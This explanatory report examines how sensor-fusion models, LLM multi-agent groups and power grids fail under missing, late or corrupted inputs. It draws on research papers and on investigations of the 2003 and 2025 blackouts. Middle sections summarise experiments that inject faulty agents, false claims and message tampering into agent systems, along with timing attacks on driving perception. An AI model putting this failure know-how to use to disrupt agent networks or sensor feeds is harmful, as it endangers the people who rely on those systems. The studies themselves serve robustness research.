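### How a fusion model combines its sensors

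A fusion model takes data from several sensors and returns one answer, such as a list of vehicles with their positions. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, sorts these models by the stage at which they join the data. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data, for example by laying laser distance points over camera pixels, and runs one network on the result. Late fusion runs a separate network for each sensor and combines their conclusions. If a sensor drops out, late fusion loses only that sensor's conclusion, but it misses fine detail that shows up only when two sensors' data are examined together. Most current models join the data at a middle stage, after each sensor's own network has turned its data into a grid of numbers called a feature map.

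The simplest way to join these maps is to stack them and pass them to the next layer together, as Paek and Kong (2025) explain in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*. This is fast and accurate, but the next layer was trained with every map present. If the camera fails, the layer still computes with the zeros or noise that replace the camera's map.

The alternative is attention, in which the network scores how relevant each sensor's data is, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average. If the training included failed sensors, the network can give a failed sensor a weight close to zero. But in its usual form, attention needs far more computing power, because the network compares every patch of the scene from every sensor with every other patch.

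### Taking a sensor away

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed one sensor at a time from BEVFusion, a well-established model that stacks feature maps from cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). They tested it on street scenes and scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding objects without false alarms. They also retrained the model on scenes with one sensor missing and compared both versions with a rival design, UniBEV.

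| Sensors working | BEVFusion | BEVFusion, modified and retrained | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and lidar | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.642 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

Without lidar, the original model detected almost nothing, although six cameras were still providing good images. The retrained version was trained on each scene three times, once with both sensors, once with lidar alone and once with cameras alone. It recovered most of the lost performance when the cameras were missing, but much less when the lidar was. Retraining took three times as many examples and slightly lowered a broader detection score with both sensors working, from 0.703 to 0.697. UniBEV performed best with cameras alone, but scored about three points lower than the others when both sensors worked.

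A similar method in *MambaFusion* (2026) drops inputs at random during training, with a probability of 15 per cent. The model kept 85 per cent of its precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. Training for missing sensors doesn't always reduce accuracy. Paek and Kong trained a model on all seven combinations of camera, lidar and radar, and its score for detecting cars with every sensor working rose from 77.5 to 79.3 per cent.

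Their results also show that a sensor's importance changes with the weather. Across all conditions, losing the lidar lowered performance by 27 points and losing the radar lowered it by 3. In heavy snow, losing either one lowered it by about 9 points. A platform's designers therefore can't give its data feeds a fixed ranking by importance. The same was true of the lines in the simulated North American grid.

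Damaged sensors are harder to handle than absent ones because the model must detect the damage. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) states that a model can perform worse with an added corrupted sensor than with one sound sensor alone, and gives losses of 5 to 16 percentage points for leading models. A model that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing model.

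### When a late sensor is worse than a dead one

Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, delayed the camera images in a self-driving car's detection model by a tenth of a second but kept the lidar and radar data current. The table gives their F1 scores (in per cent), which combine the share of objects found with the share of detections that were right.

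| Model and camera | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, camera on time | 52.8 | 32.1 | 28.2 |
| Standard model, camera 0.1 seconds late | 36.6 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Standard model, no camera | 52.9 | 30.9 | 30.1 |
| Trained on some late data, camera 0.1 seconds late | 52.1 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Trained on some late data, camera on time | 52.4 | 30.8 | 28.5 |

Losing the camera did almost no harm, but slightly late camera images made the standard model miss nearly every pedestrian. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so the laser points from a pedestrian land on the wrong part of the image. The standard model had trained with missing sensors but not with late ones. It also received the time difference between the sensors as an input, but this didn't help because it had not learned what a large difference meant.

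Adding about one late example for every eighty normal ones restored most of the performance lost to delay, and lowered performance by at most 1.3 points when the camera was on time. Adding about one for every five made the model worse whether the camera was late or on time. Fan and colleagues recommend using late data up to a limit of, say, 150 milliseconds and dropping the sensor beyond that. Dropping the lidar would reduce performance much more than dropping the camera, since these models rely on it most. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that a delay of a single lidar frame cut the precision of some detection models by up to 88.5 per cent.

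Fusion also adds delay. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) notes that cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second and lidars 10 to 20 scans, so the software has to hold some data back while it aligns the timestamps.

Cars that send sensor data to one another are closer to a command platform, because the data crosses a radio link. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) found that, in fog and heavy rain, the model that performed best without delay was very sensitive to it, and a different model was best at delays between 200 and 600 milliseconds. A buyer who tested only with perfect links would therefore have picked the wrong model for those delays. In *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026), models with irregular delays of half a second sometimes produced duplicated or shifted detections, which on a commander's map would show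 one truck twice or in a place it had already left.

### Why the model gives no warning

A detection model returns a list of objects, each with a confidence score. If it misses a truck, the truck isn't on the list, so there is no low score to alert anyone. For the objects it does list, the score reflects what the model learned in training, usually with all sensors working, so the score need not fall when a sensor goes missing.

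In a review of research on missing sensors, Moayedikia found that studies had measured almost only accuracy. None of the reviewed methods came with a check on whether the model's confidence stayed realistic when an input disappeared. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical tool, makes a model return a set of possible answers and uses test cases to make the set wide enough to contain the right answer, say, 90 per cent of the time. It doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the guarantee holds only if the cases in use resemble the test cases, and they no longer do once a sensor has dropped out.

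Moayedikia's solution sets a separate width for every combination of working sensors, so the model returns a wider set when it has less information. In tests on one artificial problem and three real datasets, the sets contained the right answer at the intended rate whichever inputs were missing. But three sensors have seven combinations and ten have 1,023, so a platform with thousands of feeds would have to group them. The method also records only whether each sensor is present, so a feed that is late or half empty would count as present. The experiments on late cameras suggest that such feeds are more dangerous than missing ones.

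### One faulty agent in a group

Language-model agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps, and several can divide up a job by sending each other messages. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in each group faulty. They tested six existing systems, two for each of three layouts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Average scores out of 100 fell by 23.7 points in chains, where each agent passes work to the next, by 10.5 in flat groups, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for hierarchies, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent, so the ranking of the layouts is more reliable than the sizes of the falls.

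Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question and can compare them. Faults in agents that hand out tasks did more harm than faults in those that carry them out. In a chain of three coding agents, injected errors cut the score from 76 to 41. Adding a reviewing agent and telling the others to challenge what they received brought it back up to 74.

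Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat the spread of one false claim like an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to each agent that reads its messages with probability β, and an agent that has adopted it gives it up with probability δ. While few agents have adopted the claim, it spreads if

βρ > δ

Here ρ, the spectral radius of the message network, measures how strongly messages feed back among the agents. It is 5 for six agents that all read one another, and about 2.2 for a hub that exchanges messages with five others. The condition resembles the percolation rule that pk must exceed 1, except that here an error survives. In a one-way chain ρ is zero because no message comes back, so the condition does not predict any spread, even though an error by the first agent can still reach the last.

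In these runs, agents took up the claim at a rate β of 37 per cent in a mesh and 67 per cent in a star around one hub, and gave it up at a rate δ of at most 2.5 per cent per round. Even a small group was therefore far above the threshold. By the end, the claim had reached 82 to 100 per cent of the agents, depending on the layout.

### Lost, late and partial messages between agents

The study closest to an attack on links is Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*. They interfered with messages between agents in more than 15,000 runs of 100 web, software and office tasks. In the chain layout, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides. In the hierarchy, one supervisor instructs the worker and receives its evidence. The third layout is the chain with a bypass, which also sends the worker's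 evidence straight to the deciding agent. (Zhou and colleagues call it "flat", but it is not the all-to-all layout that Huang and colleagues give that name.)

| Layout | Fall in score with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Agents that adopted a false claim (Xie and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite a message fault (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.7 points | 92% | 3.3% |
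| Hierarchy or star | 5.5 points | 100% | 3.2% |
| All-to-all or mesh | 10.5 points | 98% | – |
| Chain with a bypass | – | – | 53.0% |

The hierarchy does best in one column and worst, or level with the worst, in the others. The agent at the top could compare several independent answers in Huang and colleagues' systems, but had only one worker's evidence in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy. A second source that the fault has not affected seems to protect a group, whatever the group's structure.

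The position of the fault confirms this. When the worker's evidence was lost on the way to the next agent, the bypass raised the success rate by about 66 points. When the fault hit an earlier message, before the two routes separated, the bypass changed the rate by less than one point. In one group of web tasks, agents could also recover from a lost observation by looking again. Of 110 runs in chains and hierarchies, 82 received a later copy of the data, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed.

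The very low success rates for chains and hierarchies partly reflect the test's design. The chain had no second route and, by default, no resending, so a lost message often made the run fail. The scoring could also require that the right evidence had arrived. In one example, the final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because three pieces of evidence were missing.

Among the failures with complete records, 21 per cent were silent, meaning that they gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76 per cent when part of the message was missing, 26 per cent when the content was wrong, 10 per cent when an old message replaced a new one, and zero when the evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. Of the effects an attack on a link can have, partial data was therefore the hardest for these agents to notice, and total loss of the message was the easiest. The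 bypass removed many of the obvious failures but few of the silent ones, which made up 52 per cent of the failures that remained, compared with 19 per cent in the chain.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a check that rejected incomplete or inconsistent evidence and fetched it again. The check rescued all 18 test runs in the chain when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the same fault also hit the second delivery.

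Other 2026 experiments degraded agents for long periods instead of disturbing single messages. In *MeshHeal* (2026), the accuracy of a system built on AutoGen, a common agent framework, fell from 79 to 42 per cent when some of its six agents degraded. A system that detected weak agents and routed work around them stayed at about 83 per cent, but it processed more than three times as much text per task. *MA-Mesh* (2026) tested a similar recovery layer on web development under several faults at once. Accuracy was 50 per cent with the layer and zero without it.

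Merging reports can lose information even without a fault. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), when several branches met in one agent, the combined answer often omitted facts that had arrived through only one branch. A command platform could lose an important detection this way if only one sensor made it.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Agents are best at checking each other's work when they make different mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates how much a coordinator helps if agents err independently. If five agents each get their part of a task wrong 10 per cent of the time and nobody checks, the whole task fails 41 per cent of the time. If a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors, the task fails 12 per cent of the time. Baran's case for extra links also assumed that failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI models.

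*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both get wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Switching to a better model from another supplier may therefore add less diversity than it appears to.

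An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found extreme cases in which 37 models all failed the same 160 questions of a large test and all gave the same wrong answer to one of them.

These figures count only cases in which both models are wrong, so they don't show how much a second opinion helps. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. At least one of its 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model had the right answer for about nine in ten of the questions that the vote got wrong. Disagreement between models could therefore flag answers for a person to check, even where voting fails. It would also raise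 many false alarms, since some models will disagree with correct answers too.

Shared input has a similar effect to a shared model. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave false information to either one agent in a group or all of them, using three language models and six layouts. Accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it, and by 16 to 27 points when all did. Even the most accurate model lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received it. In one mesh, where each agent could check the others, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 per cent because every agent had read the same false information.

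Both are common-cause failures, and a map of links does not show them. Suppose a hundred units each run their own copy of one recognition model, on separate servers with separate power and radios. They look independent on the map, and removing any one leaves the other ninety-nine connected. But if the model mistakes a certain kind of bus for a rocket launcher, all hundred units will make that mistake whenever they see one. To show this, the map would need a node for the model, with a dependency link to every unit. In percolation terms, that node is the largest hub in the network. A second server would not help, just as it would not help with Maven's reliance on Anthropic.

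An attack on links could trigger such a failure. If jamming deprives many units of the same sensor feed, their identical models will tend to make the same errors. A unit that asked its neighbour for a second opinion would then get the same error back. None of these experiments tested this combination, but their separate results on missing inputs and shared errors make it plausible.

### From streets and exam questions to a command post

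The sensor experiments use cameras and lidars fixed to one car, or to a few cars close together. Essl and colleagues used scenes from Boston and Singapore, and Paek and Kong scored detection of vehicles up to 72 metres away. A command platform combines data from drones, satellites and intercepted radio signals, which may be collected many kilometres and several minutes apart. Its models also look for objects that their owners hide or imitate with decoys, whereas drivers on public roads don't try to avoid detection.

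So the percentages do not carry over, and neither does the limit of 150 milliseconds. A delay does harm when an object has moved too far for the software to match one sensor's report with another's. A car's software matches reports to within a metre or so, while a platform that accepts reports 100 metres apart as the same truck could tolerate a delay of about seven seconds if the truck is moving at 50 kilometres an hour. The pattern is more likely to carry over, because it comes from how the models work. A model copes with the faults it was trained on but can fail badly on others, and late data can do more harm than missing data.

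The agents in these studies answered questions, shopped online and wrote code, often using small models that anyone can download. Stronger models might notice a missing field more often, but they cannot restore information that never reached them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, changing the model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while adding the bypass rescued 19 to 27 per cent. A military staff also has people who can telephone someone and ask, which none of the tests allowed. The Army's field trials of NGC2 are a better guide on this point.

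The experiments on shared models apply most directly to command networks. Kim and colleagues measured how often different models agree, but units on one platform may all run the same model. Identical copies with the same input and settings will normally give the same answer, right or wrong.

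## Three blackouts as investigators reconstructed them

Laboratory tests show how an AI model handles missing data, but not how a whole system, including its staff and safety devices, fails. Blackouts are better evidence for that because official investigators reconstruct them, often to the second, from recordings, control-room logs and interviews. Three of the largest were in North America in 2003, Italy in 2003, and Spain and Portugal in 2025.

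### North America, 2003: an hour without alarms

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand in eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, on the grid of the utility FirstEnergy. The main source is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

FirstEnergy's control-room software collected readings from the grid and raised an alarm when a line switched off or a reading crossed a limit. Soon after 14:14 the alarm program stalled while processing one event, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the software kept collecting correct readings and passing them to neighbouring companies. But operators cannot watch every reading on a large grid at once, so they rely on alarms. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself, so the lack of alarms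 seemed to mean that nothing was wrong.

At 14:41 the server that ran the alarm program failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, but the alarm program was still stalled, so the fault moved with it and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds now took up to 59. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, so stale data made the grid look steady. The company's computer staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed everything. They did not check with the operators, who first told them about the missing alarms at 15:42.

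Meanwhile, FirstEnergy lost three major lines, each to an overgrown tree. The first failed at 15:05:41 at 44 per cent of its permitted load, the second at 15:32:03 at 88 per cent, and the third at 15:41:35 at 93 per cent. As in the overload models, each loss pushed more current onto the remaining lines, but none of the three was over its limit when it failed. The common cause was that FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the space beneath all three. The afternoon was also hot, and the wind that cools the lines had dropped. Investigators found no earlier lasting outage caused by trees on any of these lines since the start of 2001.

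At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, called FirstEnergy to report that a line the two companies shared had briefly switched off. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. A nuclear plant, FirstEnergy's own eastern control centre and regional coordinators also called about possible line failures. The operators checked these reports against out-of-date information about the grid and trusted that information over the calls.

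One of the coordinators, the Midwest ISO (MISO), was supposed to provide a second check. It used a state estimator, software that combines measurements from many places into one consistent picture of the grid, so that another program can test what would happen if a further line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because it still treated an out-of-service line as working. An analyst corrected the entry but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but by then a second line, in another coordinator's area, had failed without the software registering it, and the estimator again found no solution. The second line's failure had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. MISO's tools were fully working again at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

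### The hour and the six minutes

The two halves of the afternoon differed greatly in what people could have done. For an hour from 15:05, the loss of certain further lines or plants would have caused dangerous overloads on FirstEnergy's grid. The investigators concluded that the blackout was preventable. Their simulations showed that cutting power transfers by 350 megawatts, as AEP had requested to relieve the third line, would have made little difference. Only cutting off a significant number of customers around Cleveland would have worked. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority and the duty to do that.

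By 15:42 the operators knew enough to call the situation precarious. They discussed restarting the whole control system, which would have fixed the alarms, but decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart. That decision was defensible, but nobody ordered the cuts either.

The fast phase began at 16:05:57, when a fourth major line, Sammis-Star, failed. More lines in Ohio failed between 16:08:59 and 16:09:07. At 16:10:36 lines and power plants in Michigan began to trip, or be disconnected automatically by their protective devices. Nine seconds later the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, and by 16:12 it had split into several electrical islands. Rescheduling transfers between companies, the usual way to relieve an overloaded line, takes 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. Operators could not have diagnosed the problem, agreed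 on a remedy and carried it out in the time left.

Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The estimated cost in the United States was $4 billion to $10 billion.

### Italy, 2003: a line that could wait fifteen minutes

At 03:00 on 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about 6,950 megawatts, a quarter of the power it was using. Much of the rest of this account of the night comes from the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe.

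At 03:01 a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy flashed over to a tree and disconnected. Operators can normally reconnect a line after a flashover, but this time a safety device blocked the reconnection because the electrical angle between the line's two ends was 42 degrees, above the limit of 30. A second Swiss line took up much of the current, which brought it to about 110 per cent of its capacity. It could carry that much for about 15 minutes before it became hot enough to sag too far.

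The Swiss coordination centre, ETRANS, had one operator on shift, who spent ten minutes on the attempts to reconnect the first line and on possible remedies within Switzerland before calling the Italian grid operator at 03:11. Under the Swiss checklist for this failure, the ETRANS operator was supposed to ask Italy to stop its pumps, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to push water uphill for later use. The Italian grid operator could have ordered them off within about five minutes. The ETRANS operator instead asked for a cut of 300 megawatts. Italy made the cut at 03:21, but it was too small, and at 03:25:21 the second line also hit a tree.

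Who was at fault is still partly unresolved. ETRANS says its operator told Rome about the lost line and the overload, but the Italian operator says the caller mentioned neither and only asked for the 300 megawatts. Neither side gave the investigators a recording. The Swiss energy office, SFOE, blamed a slow Italian response and described the causes in UCTE's interim report as mere triggers. UCTE's final account puts more weight on the call, which came late and asked for the wrong thing. Its committee concluded that the operators did not know they had only 15 minutes.

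After the second line failed, the other connections to Italy tripped within about 12 seconds, leaving the country isolated and 6,646 megawatts short. When an alternating-current grid has too little supply, its generators slow down and its frequency falls below the normal 50 hertz. Automatic devices responded by disconnecting pumps and customers that were using about 10,900 megawatts, far more than the missing imports, and the frequency steadied briefly at around 49 hertz. But generators totaling about 7,500 megawatts were also dropping out, so supply stayed below demand. At 47.5 hertz the remaining plants disconnected to prevent damage. The country lost power two and a half minutes after it was isolated.

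The separation caused very low voltage in northern Italy, and the grid lost 21 of its 50 large thermal units before the frequency reached 47.5 hertz. Some needed power from the grid to run their boiler pumps or magnetise their generators. Five had a frequency limit set too cautiously and disconnected early, removing 620 megawatts of supply. Plants can protect themselves by switching to supply only their own equipment, but only eight of the 31 thermal units that tried succeeded.

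An earlier separation in May 1993 suggests that the low voltage mattered more than the lost imports alone. Most of the Italian grid was also cut off then and left 4,100 megawatts short, but the same kind of automatic cuts stabilised its frequency at about 48.8 hertz. No voltage collapse knocked out generators that time. *The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) attributes the 2003 failure to automatic cuts that could not shed enough load. The cuts did fall short, but UCTE's committee found that the scheme itself had worked properly. Much of the demand left on a Sunday night came from homes that the rules protected from disconnection.

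Power returned to nearly all of the north before 08:00, to the centre around noon, to the rest of the mainland at 17:00 and to Sicily at 21:40. The last customers waited 18 hours and 12 minutes.

### Did failing communications bring down the Italian grid?

In network science, the Italian blackout is the standard example of failures spreading back and forth between two networks. A 2010 paper by Buldyrev and colleagues attributes it to "the coupling between the electrical power and communication networks". The paper's map of Italy shows one power station failing, the servers that depended on it stopping, and more power stations stopping without those servers. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (Parandehgheibi and Modiano, 2013) presents the same sequence as fact, crediting a 2008 study by Rosato and colleagues, and adds that the blackout affected 55 million people.

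The official investigation did not find this cascade. UCTE's committee named four root causes: the line that could not be reconnected, the lack of urgency about the second line, the unstable voltage and angle at separation, and possibly poor tree-cutting. None involves a communications network that lost power. The committee also used owners' reports to tabulate why 62 thermal units tripped. The causes include overheated exhaust gas, falling frequency and turbine faults, but not a lost control link.

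Communications did not fail until 06:31, three hours after the collapse. The national control centre in Rome then stopped receiving signals from the Florence area and the north of Rome, because the telecommunications network that carried them was unavailable. The signals did not return until 13:17. Those from Naples and Palermo stopped at 08:50, one for three hours and the other for more than four. The committee does not explain the outage, though the most likely cause is hours without mains power. It judged that the first loss had little effect on restoration times, but that the later ones complicated the work in central and southern Italy. Engineers gave instructions by telephone, and crews drove to substations to operate switches by hand. The restoration plan had allowed for this, since crews could carry out its first steps without any communication.

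The 2008 study does not show communications failures disabling the power grid either. According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), Rosato and colleagues simulated the Italian high-voltage grid and the backbone of an Italian internet network, and made each communications node depend on the nearest point in the grid. The grid did not depend on the communications nodes, so whatever the study said in words about the blackout, its model could show power failures disabling communications but not the reverse. The survey lists this as a weakness.

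So the two-way cascade comes from later modelling and retellings of it, and the record of 2003 supports only one direction, during the recovery. Neither the mathematics of interdependent networks nor the experiments with superconducting films depend on this example, but the theory loses its best-known real case, and claims that the Italian blackout confirmed it deserve little weight. Valdez and colleagues accept, in line with simulations by Korkali and colleagues, that a control system whose faults never disable the grid can only make it more robust.

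The Ohio blackout complicates that rule. FirstEnergy's computer failure did harm by keeping operators from acting in the hour when they still could. It did not switch off any lines, so a map of dependency links would have shown no arrow from the alarm server to the grid, even though the grid depended on the server through its operators.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: each loss raised the voltage

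At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E is the European association of grid operators that now covers UCTE's old territory. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* investigation set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, which published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel called this the first blackout of its kind because the cascade started with excessive voltage. Such blackouts may not stay unusual. In April 2026 another expert panel traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage, Balkan Green Energy News reported.

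The mechanism depends on reactive power, a flow of energy that swings back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, while long lines that carry little current produce it and raise the voltage. If a power plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects because the voltage is too high, the grid loses both that absorption and the plant's output. Both losses raise the voltage further, the second because some lines then carry less current, and the next plant reaches its own limit. Small rooftop solar units add to the rise when they disconnect, because their neighbourhoods then draw more power from the main grid and leave less to travel along the long lines.

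The panel's briefing slides, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), give the main steps:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar plants disconnect around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar plants disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of solar and wind plants disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula drops out of step with the rest of Europe |
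| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The first three steps removed about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds, around 8 per cent of Spanish demand. The voltage was above 110 per cent of its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to an excerpt from the final report reprinted by the legal blog gruizlegal (2026). European rules for classifying incidents count a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that set off the blackout was too short to count as one.

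The first warning signs came that morning. Voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30, and in several oscillations power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped these by following their agreed procedure, which reduced the flow on some lines and so raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators, who switched the reactors by hand, had no time to connect the rest. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, also found that few such devices in Spain switched automatically.

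Other sources of voltage control were also weak. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so a drop in output raised the voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the grid operator's reference values called for. The last line of defence, the automatic disconnection of customers, worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of supply. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting them pushed the voltage up further.

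### Why the protection settings spread the failure

Every power plant has relays that disconnect it when the voltage could damage its equipment. The voltage at which they trip determines how far an overvoltage spreads. Elsewhere in Europe, a 400-kilovolt grid normally stays below 420 kilovolts, but Spanish rules allowed 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine's account of the final report. Older plants could therefore have no margin between the highest allowed voltage and the voltage that disconnected them.

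Some plants were set to trip even earlier than the rules permitted. Others measured voltage away from the point where they joined the grid, or disconnected instantly, with no delay to let a short peak pass. Enlit also highlights these problems in the panel's findings. Each setting makes sense for an owner protecting expensive machinery, but many plants had similar limits, so one rise in voltage could disconnect several within a second. This common-cause failure then fed a cascade, as the losses pushed the remaining plants over their limits.

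The exact course of the cascade may never be known. According to the panel's report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), some plant owners had no recordings of the fault, so the panel could not establish why their units had tripped. Many events also happened so close together that clocks at different sites were not accurate enough to order them. Investigators of a failed command platform would need synchronised logs from every unit, including those that lost contact, and might well not have them.

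The parties have stressed different causes. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that the combination of events went far beyond what the standard safety rule covers, which is the loss of any single element of the grid. That account favors Red Eléctrica, which is responsible for running the grid. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the Spanish government's inquiry first listed insufficient capacity to control voltage, followed by the oscillations and the plants that disconnected "apparently improperly". The inquiry ruled out a cyberattack. The panel declined to pick a single cause, and assigning blame was outside its task.

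Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and Portugal 5,900, according to figures that the trade publication Digital Substation took from the final report. Restoring a dead grid requires outside power or black-start plants, which can start up without the grid. One line from France was live again at 13:35, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Portugal's two black-start plants had failed in earlier attempts and started only at 16:11 and 17:26. The transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain, nearly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. By 07:00, Red Eléctrica had restored 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand.

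### From power grids to command networks

| | North America, 2003 | Italy, 2003 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | 61,800 MW | about 27,000 MW | about 31,500 MW |
| First warning | line lost at 15:05 | line lost at 03:01 | voltage swings from 10:30 |
| Time to act before the fast phase | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | about two hours, with less clear signs |
| Fast phase | about 6 minutes | under 3 minutes | about 90 seconds |
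| Restoration | up to 4 days, longer in Ontario | 18 hours | about 16 hours |

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared the two blackouts of 2003 with others of the period and found that in all of them a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other weaknesses that happened to be present. The Iberian blackout fits this pattern too. In each blackout the grid had used up its safety margin well before the fast phase, and the people in charge did not recognise how little was left. Once the fast phase began, most of the damage came from devices that disconnected healthy equipment to protect it.

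A command network has more slack than a power grid because its messages can be delayed, but a grid must deliver current as it is generated. A gun crew can also carry on without the platform and not damage its gun, whereas a generator running on a failing grid may wreck itself. The network's designers or the tempo of operations can remove this slack.

Protective rules could still produce something like the Iberian spiral. Drones that relay messages for one another might all be programmed to fly home when their link delay exceeds the same limit. When the first few leave, the others must carry their traffic, so delays grow and more drones reach the limit. Although each drone would be following a sensible rule, a modest amount of jamming could empty the network.

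Of these cases, the Ohio control room most resembles a command platform, because the failure there was in the information staff received. The software displayed a plausible picture, the staff trusted it over people who called with better information, and the fault carried over to the backup. An enemy who could delay or freeze a platform's feeds without setting off an alarm would create the same situation deliberately.

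Grid operators also plan for accidents. The rule that a grid must survive any single loss works because two important lines seldom fail within minutes of each other. In Italy, it gave operators 24 minutes to recover. An opponent who has found the second line can attack it without waiting for it to overheat, choose the moment when the margin is thinnest, and strike again while crews are restoring the system. The Italian crews worked by telephone and drove out to substations in the dark, but nobody was attacking the grid as they worked.

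## Cut control links in power systems, satellites and cloud services

In four well-documented cases, operators lost their links to the systems they ran. The first was a deliberate attack in Ukraine in December 2015, after which crews had to restore power. The others were an attack on satellite modems in 2022, an attack on Polish energy sites in 2025, and an accidental fault at Amazon's cloud business in 2025. The harm in each case depended largely on whether the machines at the other end of the link kept working.

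Control engineers use the term "loss of view" when operators can no longer see what their equipment is doing, and "loss of control" when they can no longer command it. Either can happen without a loss of function, in which the equipment stops doing its job. For example, a thermostat with a dead display can still keep a house warm.

### Ukraine, 2015: the links worked when the power failed

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine, all within half an hour. They opened circuit breakers, the switches that connect lines and substations, and cut power to about 225,000 customers. These figures come from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that draws on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government attributes the attack to the Russian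 state.

The power was off for several hours. At one distributor, Kyivoblenergo, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours from about 15:35, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The Washington Times (2016) reports that the outage at another distributor, Prykarpattyaoblenergo, lasted six hours. The two sources attribute the same early estimate of 80,000 customers to different companies, so the total number of customers affected is more reliable than the breakdown by company.

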